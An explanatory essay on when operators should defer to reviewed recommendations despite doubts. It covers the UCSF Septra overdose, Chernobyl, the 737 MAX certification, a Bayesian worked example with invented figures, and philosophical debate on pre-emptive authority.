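# Deferring to Reviewed Recommendations When the Reviewer Did Not Know the Situation

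## What does it mean to defer to a reviewed recommendation?

To defer to a reviewed recommendation is to act on advice, an order or a procedure because somebody has checked and approved it, while still doubting that it is right. The situation arises wherever an organisation separates checking from doing. Pharmacists approve the drug orders that nurses carry out, airlines approve the checklists that pilots follow, and software teams approve the commands that engineers run. People also increasingly act on the output of AI systems after another person or program has approved it. Reviewers often work elsewhere or at an earlier time, and do not see the conditions in which someone will act on their approval. Researchers in patient safety, aviation, social psychology and human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) have each examined part of the problem.

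A drug overdose at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) in July 2013 shows the whole sequence in unusual detail. Robert Wachter, who was chief of hospital medicine there, spoke with the staff involved and centred his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015) on the case. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), he said the hospital gave a child 39 antibiotic pills at one time when the correct dose was one.

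### The Septra overdose

The patient was 16 and had come in for a colonoscopy. An immune disease had kept him small for his age, at about 85 pounds (38.5 kilograms), according to *The Patient*, a chapter of Wachter's book. He took about a dozen medicines, including the antibiotic Septra. His usual Septra dose was one 160-milligram tablet, according to *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Seegert, 2015), which drew on a talk by Wachter.

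The error began when the pharmacist asked the resident, a doctor in training, to change her original order so that the dose would come to 160 milligrams. She typed 160, meaning the total. According to *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT* (Salber, 2015), the software kept the unit of the earlier order, which was milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Multiplied by the boy's weight, 160 became roughly 6,160 milligrams, or 38½ tablets, which most retellings round to 39. EyeWorld (2017) instead attributes the unit to a default setting for children under 40 kilograms, which would produce the same dose. The resident knew the dose she wanted and saw the number she had typed, but she missed the unit.

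The software flagged an overdose. It could compare a dose with a limit but could not distinguish serious errors from trivial ones, and clinicians constantly overrode its alerts. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue*, a page on the US government's patient-safety site, reports that colleagues had told the resident to ignore them. She had dozens of unfinished tasks and other sick children waiting, so she assumed the warning was another meaningless pop-up and closed it.

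The order then went back to Benjamin Chan, the clinical pharmacist for the children's service. *The Pharmacist*, another of Wachter's chapters, explains that Chan had to sign off on every medication order for the service because the hospital does not let orders go straight from doctor to nurse. The order on his screen had a physician's signature and the number he had asked for, and he approved it. He never saw the tablets themselves. In Wachter's telling, the staff who handled the order saw the number they expected and overlooked the unit. *The downsides of automating health care*, by the pseudonymous surgeon Skeptical Scalpel (2015), reports that the hospital's own inquiry found the satellite pharmacy where Chan was working too busy and too open to distraction.

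The 38½ tablets went through a dispensing robot, which the hospital had installed in 2010 for $7 million. The robot takes pills from the shelves and seals them in bar-coded packets, which a van carries to the wards. It worked from a drug, a quantity and a destination, and its task did not include judging whether 38½ tablets was a sensible dose. The technicians who handled the packets only sorted them by location. Chan told Wachter that the hospital had dropped the pharmacist's check on the robot because the machine was supposed to be so accurate, according to a passage Nicholas Carr quotes on his blog, Rough Type.

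Brooke Levitt, the nurse, was the first person in the chain with both the tablets and the boy in front of her. According to *The Nurse*, the chapter about her, she had come to the hospital straight from nursing school about ten months earlier. She was covering an unfamiliar ward and had only given Septra as a liquid or intravenously, so she could see that the quantity was odd but had little experience to judge it by.

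The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) describes what Levitt did next. The dose seemed like a lot to her. She thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, and decided not to. She scanned the bar code on the first packet, and the system confirmed that the dose was 39 pills. The scan could show whether the packet matched the order but not whether the order was right, and the packet and the display agreed because both came from the same faulty entry. Levitt wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. Salber adds that his mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure.

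He swallowed all of them. According to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016), he later complained of anxiety, mild confusion and tingling so strong that he felt numb all over. He then had a grand mal seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

### Operator, reviewer and sign-off

Levitt was the *operator*, the person who carries out a recommendation and sees the conditions on the spot. A pilot, a control-room worker or an on-call engineer can also be an operator. A *reviewer* is a person, committee or program that checks a recommendation before the operator acts on it. Chan was a reviewer, and so were the overdose alert and the bar-code system, though those two each tested only one narrow thing.

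A *sign-off* is the recorded result of a review that lets a recommendation go ahead. Chan's approval in the electronic record was a sign-off. Levitt had no access to the thinking behind it, only an order on a screen, sealed packets and a scanner that found a match. An operator learns from a sign-off that a check took place, but usually not what the checker looked at.

The *operational context* is the set of facts about the equipment, patient, timing or surroundings that determine whether a recommendation is safe here and now. For the Septra order, it included the boy's weight, the strength of each tablet, and the half cup of pills that Levitt had to give him. Some of this was data that a reviewer could consult remotely, such as the weight the software used to calculate the dose, but only someone on the ward could see the half cup of pills.

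*Deference* is acting on another's judgement instead of one's own while still having a doubt. Levitt thought the dose looked too big, but she acted on the judgement of the people and machines before her.

### Agreement, threats and unnoticed errors

Other states of mind can produce the same behaviour as deference. One is agreement, in which no doubt is left. If Levitt had phoned the pharmacy and heard a convincing reason for 39 tablets, she would have given them because she believed the dose was right. Her actual state of mind was fairly close to agreement, because she had guessed, without checking, that a research programme might explain the dose, and this must have eased her doubt somewhat. She told Wachter that, as she gave the boy the pills, she was thinking what a good kid he was to take them all. Doubt can fade within minutes once a person begins to act, so the test for deference has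 to apply to the moment when the person decides to go ahead.

Obedience under threat is also different from deference. A nurse who carries out an order she is sure is wrong, because a superior will punish her for refusing, has not let anyone's judgement replace her own, and she would refuse if the threat were removed. The published accounts mention no threat to Levitt, but they do mention milder pressures. The hospital's inquiry pointed to a culture that may have discouraged questioning both authority and the computer, and Wachter has said that some staff fear looking incompetent if they query an order. These pressures grow with the authority gradient, which is the difference in rank or standing between two people as it affects whether the junior one speaks up. They can accompany deference without turning it into coercion, as long as the operator gives the other party's judgement some credit.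 Levitt did, because she supposed that someone knew something she did not.

The last thing that can be mistaken for deference is failing to notice that anything is wrong. PSNet describes an emergency patient whose record held a correct order for 800 milligrams of phenytoin, an anti-seizure drug. The nurse misread it as 8,000 milligrams and gave that amount, and the patient died several minutes later. The drug came in 250-milligram vials, so the nurse's dose required thirty-two vials instead of four. That is as strange a quantity as 39 tablets, but PSNet attributes the error to a misreading and doesn't mention any doubt that the nurse set aside. The order was also correct, so following it would have given the patient a safe dose, and a warning against trusting approved orders would not have addressed the error.

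Wachter discusses Levitt's decision as automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without properly weighing other available evidence. Automation bias overlaps with deference, but it can occur in someone who never feels any doubt, and people can defer to a committee or a colleague with no machine involved.

### Two conditions

This pattern occurs only when the operator has a doubt and the reviewer lacked the facts relevant to it, though either can be true without the other.

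Suppose a technician at a waterworks thinks the day's chlorine setting is too high. The technician has not seen that morning's test results, which showed contamination after a storm, but the chemist who approved the setting had them. The reviewer therefore had the facts that would settle the technician's doubt. A technician who goes along with the setting is relying on a better-informed colleague in the ordinary way, and can be faulted at most for not asking.

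Suppose an on-call engineer restarts a server by following a procedure that a committee approved in the spring. Over the summer, another team moved the payroll database onto that server, but neither the committee nor the engineer knew about the move. The restart interrupts the payroll run. The engineer had no doubts to suppress, so encouraging engineers to speak up would not have helped.

The Septra overdose plainly meets the condition about doubt. It also meets the condition about missing facts, although part of the failure was an ordinary reviewing mistake, since Chan had the order in front of him, unit included. But he did not see the heap of tablets it produced, which might have stopped him. Skeptical Scalpel thinks a pharmacist counting out the pills by hand would probably have questioned the order, and Carr is more confident still. The same heap troubled Levitt, and by the hospital's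 design only she would see it with the patient beside her.

An operator can usually confirm only half of this. Levitt knew she had a doubt, but she did not know what Chan had examined or why the resident had closed the warning, and the research-programme idea led her to assume they had good reasons. Finding out would once have taken less effort. Wachter told PSNet that before electronic records, an uneasy nurse would have tapped the doctor on the shoulder and asked for a second look, whereas now the doctor is two floors away at a computer.

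### Why organisations want deference

Hospitals, airlines and software companies build review into their work because it catches errors, and a review achieves little if operators feel free to disregard its results. Hospital staff had good reason to trust the kinds of devices that failed in San Francisco. Poon, Keohane and colleagues found in *Effect of Bar-Code Technology on the Safety of Medication Administration* that errors in transcribing orders disappeared after a large academic hospital introduced a bar-code system. *Evaluating the safety and efficiency of robotic dispensing systems* reports that the dispensing errors staff intercepted fell from 0.204% of prescribed medications before the robots to 0.044% in the last period studied. Wrong quantities fell from 0.107% to 0.028%.

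These are real gains in how faithfully the later steps reproduce the order. A packet of 38½ tablets counts as a dispensing success if the order was for 38½ tablets. The figures justify a nurse's confidence that the packet holds what the doctor entered, but not that the dose is right.

Wachter does not want less technology. He told PSNet that it is among the top two or three causes of harm in hospitals and also among the top two or three ways of catching errors. He also said he would not go to a hospital without electronic records or bar-coding.

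The other reason to want deference is that operators' doubts are often mistaken. A nurse like Levitt, ten months into her career and on an unfamiliar ward, with a patient who has a rare disease and a dozen prescriptions, will see many orders that surprise her, and most of them will be correct. If she stopped for each one, other patients would wait, and she would interrupt an already overloaded pharmacist. Wachter told The World that people defer to technology because they have grown used to its being "righter than we are". In Stanford Medicine's *Robert Wachter on the Digital Doctor, the Trust Gap* (2026), he said that people are not built to stay vigilant over a technology that has been right the last hundred times.

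There are few measurements of how often operators' doubts turn out to be wrong. The closest figures are for automated warnings, which, like a doubt, interrupt an order somebody has already decided on. PSNet summarises a study of one institution where clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 medication alerts in three years. Nearly all the overrides of duplicate-drug and allergy alerts were appropriate, so those overridden alerts were mostly false alarms. Most overrides of alerts about a patient's age or kidney function were inappropriate. The institution used an older, home-built system, and a nurse's unease differs from an automated alert. Still, the split suggests that a policy of heeding every objection, or of dismissing every one, would often go wrong, because the alerts' reliability varied so much with their subject.

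## What does a reviewer at a distance fail to see?

A reviewer who works elsewhere judges a description of the job, such as an order, a test plan or a written procedure. The pharmacist in the Septra case judged an order on a screen and never saw the tablets. The description may omit conditions that matter, or the conditions may change after the sign-off. Even with a full description, the reviewer may answer a narrower question than the one the operator faces, or may lack the training to see the danger.

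### How context gets lost

Aircraft manufacturers supply airlines with procedures and checklists that usually cover only the engineering demands of the equipment, according to *Designing Flightdeck Procedures*, a NASA guide by Barshi, Mauro and colleagues (2016). A manufacturer sells the same aircraft all over the world and cannot write for each airline's needs, culture and surroundings, so airlines often have to adapt the procedures themselves. If an airline skips this work, its procedures may not suit its routes and crews.

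Procedures can also go out of date because conditions change around them. An airline may replace old Boeing 737s with newer models a few at a time, until the procedures for the old ones no longer work well. After a merger, two pilots in the same cockpit may have learned different informal ways of coordinating, which no written procedure covers. A merger at least prompts somebody to ask for a new review, but when change is gradual, there is no obvious time to ask for one.

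*Investigation and bias* (Brazier, 2018) describes a procedure from the process industries for returning a compressor to service after maintenance. The people who wrote it reasoned that this was the worst case and would therefore cover every other, and they included many checks that the pipework was sound. But operators also had to restart the machine from hot standby after brief stops, when many of those checks had no purpose. The operators did not think it was their place to choose which steps to follow, so they treated the procedure as not applicable, worked from memory, and missed some necessary steps. A reviewer asked only whether the procedure was technically correct would have had to say yes, but the operators needed to know which parts of it to carry out on a hot machine.

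Specialists in different fields notice different dangers in the same text. Barshi and colleagues want anyone who writes cockpit procedures to have access to technical, operational and human-factors expertise, because a procedure governs how pilots, equipment and surroundings work together. They warn that when new equipment arrives, developers are tempted to address only the equipment's requirements. An engineer can confirm that every step is right for the machine and still miss that the crew must do one of them while busy with air traffic control.

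### Work as imagined and work as done

A remote reviewer approves what safety researchers, notably Erik Hollnagel, call *work as imagined*, which is the job as planners and managers picture it. These researchers distinguish it from *work as done*, which is what people actually do.

Some gap between written procedures and actual practice is normal. Feldman, Barshi and colleagues (2017) include a study by Antonsen, Almklov and Fenstad in *Designing Flightdeck Procedures*, a bibliography that accompanies the NASA guide of the same name. The three researchers conclude that closing the gap completely is neither possible nor desirable, though a large gap is a problem for safety management. In the case they studied, people followed procedures more closely when the procedures were few and simple and, more importantly, when workers took a direct part in introducing them.

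Writing more procedures tends not to close the gap. Brazier points out that people do most tasks without consulting a procedure, and that most of the time nothing goes wrong. Investigators who blame an accident on a missing or inadequate procedure usually have someone write a new one or lengthen the old one. Over the years the collection becomes hard to search, keep current and use on the job. Reviewers may then have approved a lot of text that operators rarely open.

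### Checking on paper and trying it out

Inspection guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes two ways to evaluate emergency operating procedures, the instructions control-room staff follow in an accident. One is a desk-top review of the procedures and related documents, and the other is a walk-through with operators. Nine Mile Point Unit 1, a nuclear plant in New York State, made a similar distinction. One OEI document for the plant covers *verification*, in which staff examined the procedures against checklists, and another covers *validation*, in which test participants worked through scenarios in a simulator and operators filled in questionnaires.

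A desk review works well for finding faults that are visible in the text. Barshi and colleagues hold that a procedure should make clear its purpose, when to use it, who performs each step and how, and how to confirm the result. A careful reader can check all of that in an office, and can also compare a pressure limit with the technical documents. In a walk-through, an operator goes through the steps at the equipment or a mock-up of it, which can reveal that a label does not match the procedure's wording, or that two steps need the same person in different rooms. A simulator adds time pressure and competing demands.

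Two incidents that Barshi and colleagues use as illustrations show why those demands matter. One crew has to abandon a takeoff because nobody set the flaps. Another follows the wrong taxiway and strays onto a runway. Both crews were working through their "before takeoff" procedure while taxiing, and the two tasks competed for their attention. An airline might respond to each incident by adding a line to a checklist, but that would leave the timing unchanged. Each step may be worded well and still cause trouble because of when the crew has to do it, which a trial is much more likely to expose than a reading.

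The same guide recommends several rounds of testing, from running through the procedure mentally to using it in a simulator and then on ordinary flights, where conditions are more complex. It also recommends having pilots from outside the development team try the procedure. In one carefully evaluated case, airline pilots made 84% fewer observed errors with new procedures developed this way. That figure covers the whole process, including analysis and writing, so it does not show how much the trials contributed.

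### Chernobyl: a reactor test treated as an electrical one

The test that led to the explosion at Chernobyl's Unit 4 on 26 April 1986 concerned what would happen if the plant lost power. The plant's designers intended a turbine still spinning after its steam had stopped to power cooling pumps for a short time. Engineers tried this at Unit 3 in 1982 and found that the current dropped too soon. Unit 4 went into service in December 1983 without a test of the arrangement, and engineers ran further tests in 1984 and 1985.

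The fullest official account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which reprints the findings of a Soviet commission under N. A. Shteynberg. The commission thought it was wrong to treat the test programme as purely electrical, because the programme changed the power supply to essential systems and interfered with protective ones. It believed the plant's designer, the reactor's chief design engineer, the scientific manager and the regulator should all have approved the programme. Soviet rules required none of those approvals, so the plant's managers could proceed on their own authority. The plant's Chief Engineer also authorised staff to disconnect the emergency core cooling system, a step in the programme.

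The people who wrote the programme did not know how the reactor would behave under the conditions they were planning. With extra pumps running, water would flow through the core faster than normal and enter it close to boiling, so a small rise in power could produce a lot of steam. In this type of reactor, the RBMK, more steam could speed up the nuclear reaction, which would produce still more steam. The control rods also had a defect. Each had a section of graphite hanging below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a fully raised rod started down, the graphite displaced neutron-absorbing water in the lower part of the core, and the reaction there briefly sped up. An emergency shutdown could therefore begin with a surge of power.

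Others in the Soviet nuclear industry did know about the rods. The effect was discovered at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The chief design organisation then told every RBMK plant that it intended to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but it never imposed the limit. According to the IAEA's advisers, it was apparently widely believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

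The night shift relied on the programme for part of what it did, since the programme called for the extra pumps and for disconnecting the emergency cooling. But the staff also departed from it. The test was planned for 700 megawatts of thermal power. Power fell to about 30 megawatts during the preparations, and the staff went ahead after raising it to only 200. To reach that level they withdrew so many control rods that, by a later calculation, the equivalent of eight remained in the core, although the rules required an immediate shutdown at 15.

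The IAEA's advisers strongly criticise the staff for changing the test on the spot instead of stopping. They also accept that no rule at the time forbade running below 700 megawatts. The staff understood that the minimum number of rods kept power evenly distributed, but did not know that the emergency shutdown depended on it. The computer that calculated the number was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result.

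It is hard to say how much a wider review of the test would have helped. The Soviet commission found nothing wrong with the test programme and thought that the accident might not have happened at 700 megawatts, though nobody had done the studies to confirm this. The IAEA's advisers are sure that independent review of the reactor's design and operation would have exposed its defects. But the designers, whose approval the commission wanted, already knew about the defect in the rods and had not fixed it, and Soviet authorities had approved the reactor although it broke their own design rules. More reviewers would have helped only if one of them had connected the known defect with the state the test might leave the reactor in.

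### The 737 MAX: approving a system that had changed

In March 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner dating from the 1960s. Two of the aircraft crashed shortly after takeoff, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019. On both flights, a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a group of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine aviation authorities outside the US, examined the certification in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

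Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight testing, it extended MCAS to low speeds because the aircraft behaved unacceptably near a stall. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, wrote that MCAS had gone from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive". Boeing did not update the certification plans, or some of the safety documents, to describe the extension. The FAA's technical staff could not have learned from the documents Boeing submitted which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer.

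The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but the information about it was scattered across revisions of documents for the previous 737 and went to groups within the FAA that had little contact with one another. The team believes that technical staff with the full details would probably have demanded a special analysis. That analysis would probably have identified the danger that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to raise and lower the nose.

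Boeing employees did much of the approving. The FAA lets selected company employees make findings on its behalf, a common arrangement in aviation. It delegated acceptance of about 40% of the certification plans at the start and more as the project went on. It later delegated safety documents on MCAS that it had at first kept for itself. The FAA's Flight Standardization Board had to evaluate what training pilots would need. During certification, the description of MCAS was removed from the draft crew operating manual, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the board therefore could not assess the training properly.

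Airlines and pilots relied on the resulting approvals. This was not deference in the strict sense, because before the first crash pilots could hardly have doubted the safety of a function their manual did not describe.

The safety analysis also depended on an assumption about how quickly pilots would react. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react, and Boeing designed around those four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second, so a false activation would shift it about 1.1 degrees before the pilot responded, which Boeing assumed a pilot could overcome. But unlike an airline pilot on a routine flight, a test pilot knows which malfunction is coming and what to do about it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the four seconds, and it cites NASA research in which airline pilots took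 substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

Testing the aircraft in a simulator would not have exposed every such problem. When the electric stabilizer controls are unavailable, pilots have to turn a wheel by hand, which can take a lot of force at high speed. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce that force.

Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure spent 18 months on their own investigation and put more of the blame on Boeing's conduct. They blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that they also found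 Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, its customers and pilots. Republicans on the committee called the report partisan.

How much distance can explain depends on whether the facts were scattered or withheld. A reviewer with enough time and staff could have pieced together facts scattered across many documents. If Boeing withheld facts, the reviewer would also have needed a way to find out what was missing.

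### What distance is good for

Boeing's in-house reviewers worked much closer to the design than the FAA did, but this had drawbacks. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure on them, which it thought might come from conflicting priorities. Company procedures also required them to try to resolve difficulties internally before involving the FAA's experts. The review team believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would likely have led to a safer design.

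Operators come under pressure too, and they can be wrong even when they see the conditions firsthand. Brazier describes an inexperienced control-room operator who sped up a compressor during a process upset, although the documented response was to shut it down. The plant had had problems earlier that day, the operator felt pressure to raise output, and the usual supervisor was away. The operator later said he should have shut down far sooner. Whoever wrote the shutdown rule could weigh the risks in advance, with no lost production to recover.

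At Chernobyl, the controller of the Kiev power grid asked the plant to postpone the test, and the unit kept supplying electricity at half power. The staff left the emergency cooling disconnected for about 11 hours. The IAEA's advisers don't think this affected the accident, but they see it as a sign of how lightly the plant treated its protective systems. They argue that production pressure is inevitable and that only a strong, independent regulator can counter it.

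A distant reviewer can recognise some dangers more easily than the people on site. An accident in 1975 at a reactor of the same type in Leningrad had already pointed to weaknesses in the design, but the staff at Chernobyl did not know its nature or causes. They also could not have learned from their own instruments what Ignalina had found about the rods. A central reviewer who collected reports from every plant could have put the two warnings together. Similarly, the crew that forgot the flaps and the crew that took the wrong taxiway might each blame a lapse of attention, while somebody reading both reports could see that the same procedure had distracted them.

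Hart credits the FAA's certification process with a major role in aviation's safety record, which he puts at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also deserve some credit, but the record is hard to reconcile with the idea that remote review is generally worthless.

A remote reviewer can use these advantages only with enough staff. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, while Boeing's in-house certification organisation had about 1,500. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found two FAA technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new engineers with limited experience of judging whether an aircraft is safe to fly.

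## How much should a passed review count against an operator's doubt?

A passed review should count heavily against an operator's doubt if the reviewer could have seen the suspected fault, and hardly at all otherwise. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how large the difference can be.

The rule is easiest to apply to odds, here the number of faulty recommendations for each sound one. The operator accounts for new evidence by multiplying the odds by a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the recommendation is faulty, divided by the probability of seeing it if the recommendation is sound. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds of a fault, a ratio above 1 raises them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

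When the evidence is a pass, the likelihood ratio is the chance that a faulty recommendation passes divided by the chance that a sound one does. Suppose pharmacists pass every sound order and catch nine out of ten wrong doses that they can read on the screen. Such a wrong dose passes with probability 0.1 and a sound order with probability 1, so the ratio is 0.1, and a pass cuts the odds of a wrong dose to a tenth of what they were. If the reviewer has no way of seeing the fault, such as the payroll database that had moved onto the engineer's server, they are just as likely to approve the restart whether or not the database is there. The ratio is then 1, and a pass leaves the odds unchanged. A stricter reviewer who rejects a fifth of all sound procedures would also reject a fifth of those with the hidden fault, so the ratio would be 0.8 divided by 0.8, which is still 1.

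The Septra overdose involved both sorts of evidence. The bar-code match had a ratio of 1 for the fault that mattered, but the nurse had some reason to give weight to the pharmacist's approval, because the unit was on his screen.

The ratio is exactly 1 only if the hidden fault is unrelated to anything reviewers can see on paper. But an author who never checks conditions on site may also be careless with arithmetic, and reviewers would catch some of those errors. A pass would then slightly lower the odds of an on-site fault.

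### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Of 10,000 recommendations, 400 have a *paper fault*, which a careful reader could find in the document, and 100 have an *on-site fault*, which only someone on site could see. No recommendation has both. Reviewers catch 90% of the paper faults and withdraw those recommendations. They pass everything else, including every recommendation with an on-site fault. A second reviewer catches 90% of the remaining paper faults and also misses every on-site fault. Operators doubt 60% of the recommendations with an on-site fault and 5% of all the others.

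| | Before review | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound recommendations | 9,500 | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Paper faults | 400 | 40 | 4 |
| On-site faults | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Recommendations with a fault | 5.0% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| On-site faults as a share of all faults | 20% | 71% | 96% |
| Chance of an on-site fault, given a doubt | 10.8% | 11.2% | 11.2% |

One review removes 360 faults, which is plainly worth doing. It also changes the mix of faults that reach operators. They learn, correctly, that reviewed recommendations are rarely faulty, but when one is, the fault is now usually one that only they could catch.

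The bottom row matters most to an operator with a doubt. After one review, operators doubt 60 of the 100 recommendations with on-site faults and 477 of the other 9,540, so about 11% of the doubted recommendations (60 of 537) have an on-site fault. With no review, they would have doubted 60 with on-site faults and 495 others, which also gives about 11%. Adding a second reviewer also makes little difference.

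The figure does change with how selective the operator's doubts are. An operator who doubts 30% of the recommendations without an on-site fault still notices 60 of the on-site faults, but also doubts 2,862 recommendations without one, so only about 2% of this operator's doubts point to an on-site fault. A new nurse on an unfamiliar ward may well be in that position.

The result is very different if the operator's doubt concerns something on paper, such as a pressure limit that looks too high. Suppose operators are just as good at sensing paper faults, doubting 60% of recommendations that have them and 5% of all others. Before the review, they would doubt 240 recommendations with paper faults and 480 others, so a doubt would be right one time in three. After the review, they would doubt 24 with paper faults and the same 480 others, so a doubt would be right less than one time in 20. The operator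 would then have good reason to go along with the sign-off.

Often, though, an operator doesn't know what the reviewer saw. Suppose an engineer thinks there is an 80% chance that the reviewers knew what was running on the server, and that reviewers who knew would overlook the problem one time in ten. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.28. If the reviewers never overlooked anything they knew about, the ratio would still be 0.2, because of the 20% chance that they didn't know. Adding reviewers who work from the same file cannot bring the ratio below 0.2, but asking the reviewers whether they knew about the database could.

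### When a pause is worth its cost

A doubt that is right 11% of the time may still be worth pausing for, depending on how much harm the pause would cause and how much it might prevent.

Let *p* be the probability that the recommendation is faulty, *H* the harm from carrying out a faulty one, *C* the cost of pausing to check, and *d* the chance that the check reveals the fault in time. An operator who goes ahead can expect a loss of *pH*. An operator who pauses pays *C* for certain and still suffers the harm if the check misses the fault, for an expected loss of *C* + *p*(1 − *d*)*H*. Pausing is the better choice when

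*C* < *pdH*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*dH*).

If the check always reveals the fault, an operator facing an 11% chance of a fault should pause whenever the fault would do more than about nine times as much harm as pausing. At 2%, it would have to do about 49 times as much. For an engineer who can settle the matter with a two-minute message, those thresholds equal about 18 minutes of work at 11% and a little over an hour and a half at 2%. The harm from interrupting a payroll run would probably exceed both.

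The value of *d* depends heavily on what the operator asks. If a nurse phones the pharmacy and asks only whether the order is approved, someone will look at the same screen again. For an on-site fault, *d* is then close to zero, and the call is a waste of time. If she mentions the half cup of tablets in front of her, the pharmacist learns something the original review did not include.

The harm from a pause also varies. Delaying a routine antibiotic for ten minutes usually does no harm, but delaying adrenaline during a cardiac arrest may kill the patient. Pauses also take up other people's time. To find the same 60 on-site faults, the more selective operator in the example would pause on about one reviewed recommendation in 18, and the less selective one on nearly one in three. If all those queries go to one overworked pharmacist, the pharmacist's other checks may suffer, and *C* is higher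 than the nurse can see from the ward.

### Should the reviewer's judgement replace the operator's?

The calculation so far treats a sign-off as one piece of evidence to weigh with others. Some philosophers think this is the wrong way to treat a genuine authority. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law and politics, argued that an authority's decision *pre-empts* a person's own reasons, meaning that it replaces them instead of being weighed with them. Linda Zagzebski extended the idea from action to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). In her account, the fact that an authority believes something "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing" it. She gives the example of stopping at a red light because the law requires it. A driver who does this may still be in a hurry and dislike fines, but neither affects the decision.

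The main argument for pre-emption is about track records. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey sets it out in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) before arguing against it. Suppose an authority makes fewer mistakes than you do on some range of questions, and you decide each question yourself but give the authority's view some extra weight. When that weight leads you to adopt the authority's view, your rate of mistakes falls to the authority's, but when you keep your own view, it stays at your own higher rate. Raz concluded that you can match the authority only by letting its judgement replace yours every time.

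Zagzebski supports this with studies in which subjects predict whether a red or a green light will flash. When green comes up 75% of the time, rats learn to choose green always and are right 75% of the time. People choose green on about three-quarters of the trials and do worse. If they pick those trials at random, they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Bias is also a danger. Lackey quotes Paulina Sliwa's point that people who distrust their own moral judgement cannot rely on further deliberation to correct it, because the deliberation may be biased too. An operator near the end of a long shift might have the same worry about any reason for putting a job off.

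The invented figures show that the track-record argument has force even when the reviewer has a blind spot. An operator who trusted every pass would be wrong about 140 of the 9,640 reviewed recommendations, or 1.5%. An operator who rejected whatever felt wrong and accepted the rest would be wrong about 553, or 5.7%, having rejected 475 sound recommendations and accepted 78 faulty ones. If the operator could only obey or refuse, and all mistakes were equally bad, obeying would be the better policy even for the doubted recommendations, since nearly nine in ten of them are sound.

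Wrongly doubting a reviewed order and wrongly trusting it are rarely equally harmful. Delaying a sound order may waste ten minutes, while carrying out a faulty one may cause a seizure. The operator can also usually pause and ask instead of choosing between the reviewer's verdict and their own.

Raz's argument also assumes that there is "no other relevant information available". An engineer who knows that the payroll database moved after the committee approved the restart procedure has such information, and in this case the committee is unusually likely to be wrong. An operator who can name a fact the reviewer lacked should usually put the chance of a fault much higher than the 11% that applies to a vague unease.

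Lackey thinks the track-record argument fails in any case. A person who gave an authority's word enough weight to outweigh everything else would do exactly as well as a person who let it replace everything else, so the argument gives no reason to prefer replacement. She also says that following the authority except when its word is highly doubtful would do better than either. But you can only judge something highly doubtful by using what else you know, which pre-emption doesn't allow.

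Zagzebski replies with a case much like the Septra overdose. If your doctor told you to take 4,000 pills an hour for life, you would be surer that this was wrong than that your doctor was a good guide to your health, so the doctor would lose authority over you. *Preemptive Authority*, a paper on outrageous expert judgements, has a similar example in which a trusted expert predicts that it will rain millstones tomorrow. According to the paper, most philosophers share the intuition that such a prediction is an excellent reason to dispute the expert's authority on the matter. Lackey objects that you could not notice the absurdity without weighing the claim against your own evidence. She also objects that Zagzebski's view makes it rational to accept whatever someone tells you as long as you still regard them as an authority.

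The Septra dose shows why that complaint matters to operators. A dose of 38½ tablets was odd enough to trouble the nurse, but not so absurd that she would conclude the hospital's pharmacists were unfit to judge doses. On Zagzebski's account, an authority's belief also gives you a reason to believe the same thing, whatever it is. The pharmacist's judgment would then give the nurse as much reason to accept 38½ tablets as to accept one.

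### When the authority lacks the operator's facts

Pre-emption need not require an operator to ignore facts that the reviewer never had. Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, quotes Raz as saying that a directive should replace "some" of a person's other reasons, and that those it replaces are "the reasons on which it depends". On a natural reading, the committee's approval of the restart did not depend on the location of a database that moved months later. The engineer could accept the committee's authority over how to restart a server and still count the database as a reason to wait.

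Zagzebski's version allows the same conclusion. She holds that authority applies within a domain, and that one way to justify it is your own conscientious judgement that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working things out yourself. An engineer could hardly make that judgement about what is running on a server today if the committee last looked at it in the spring.

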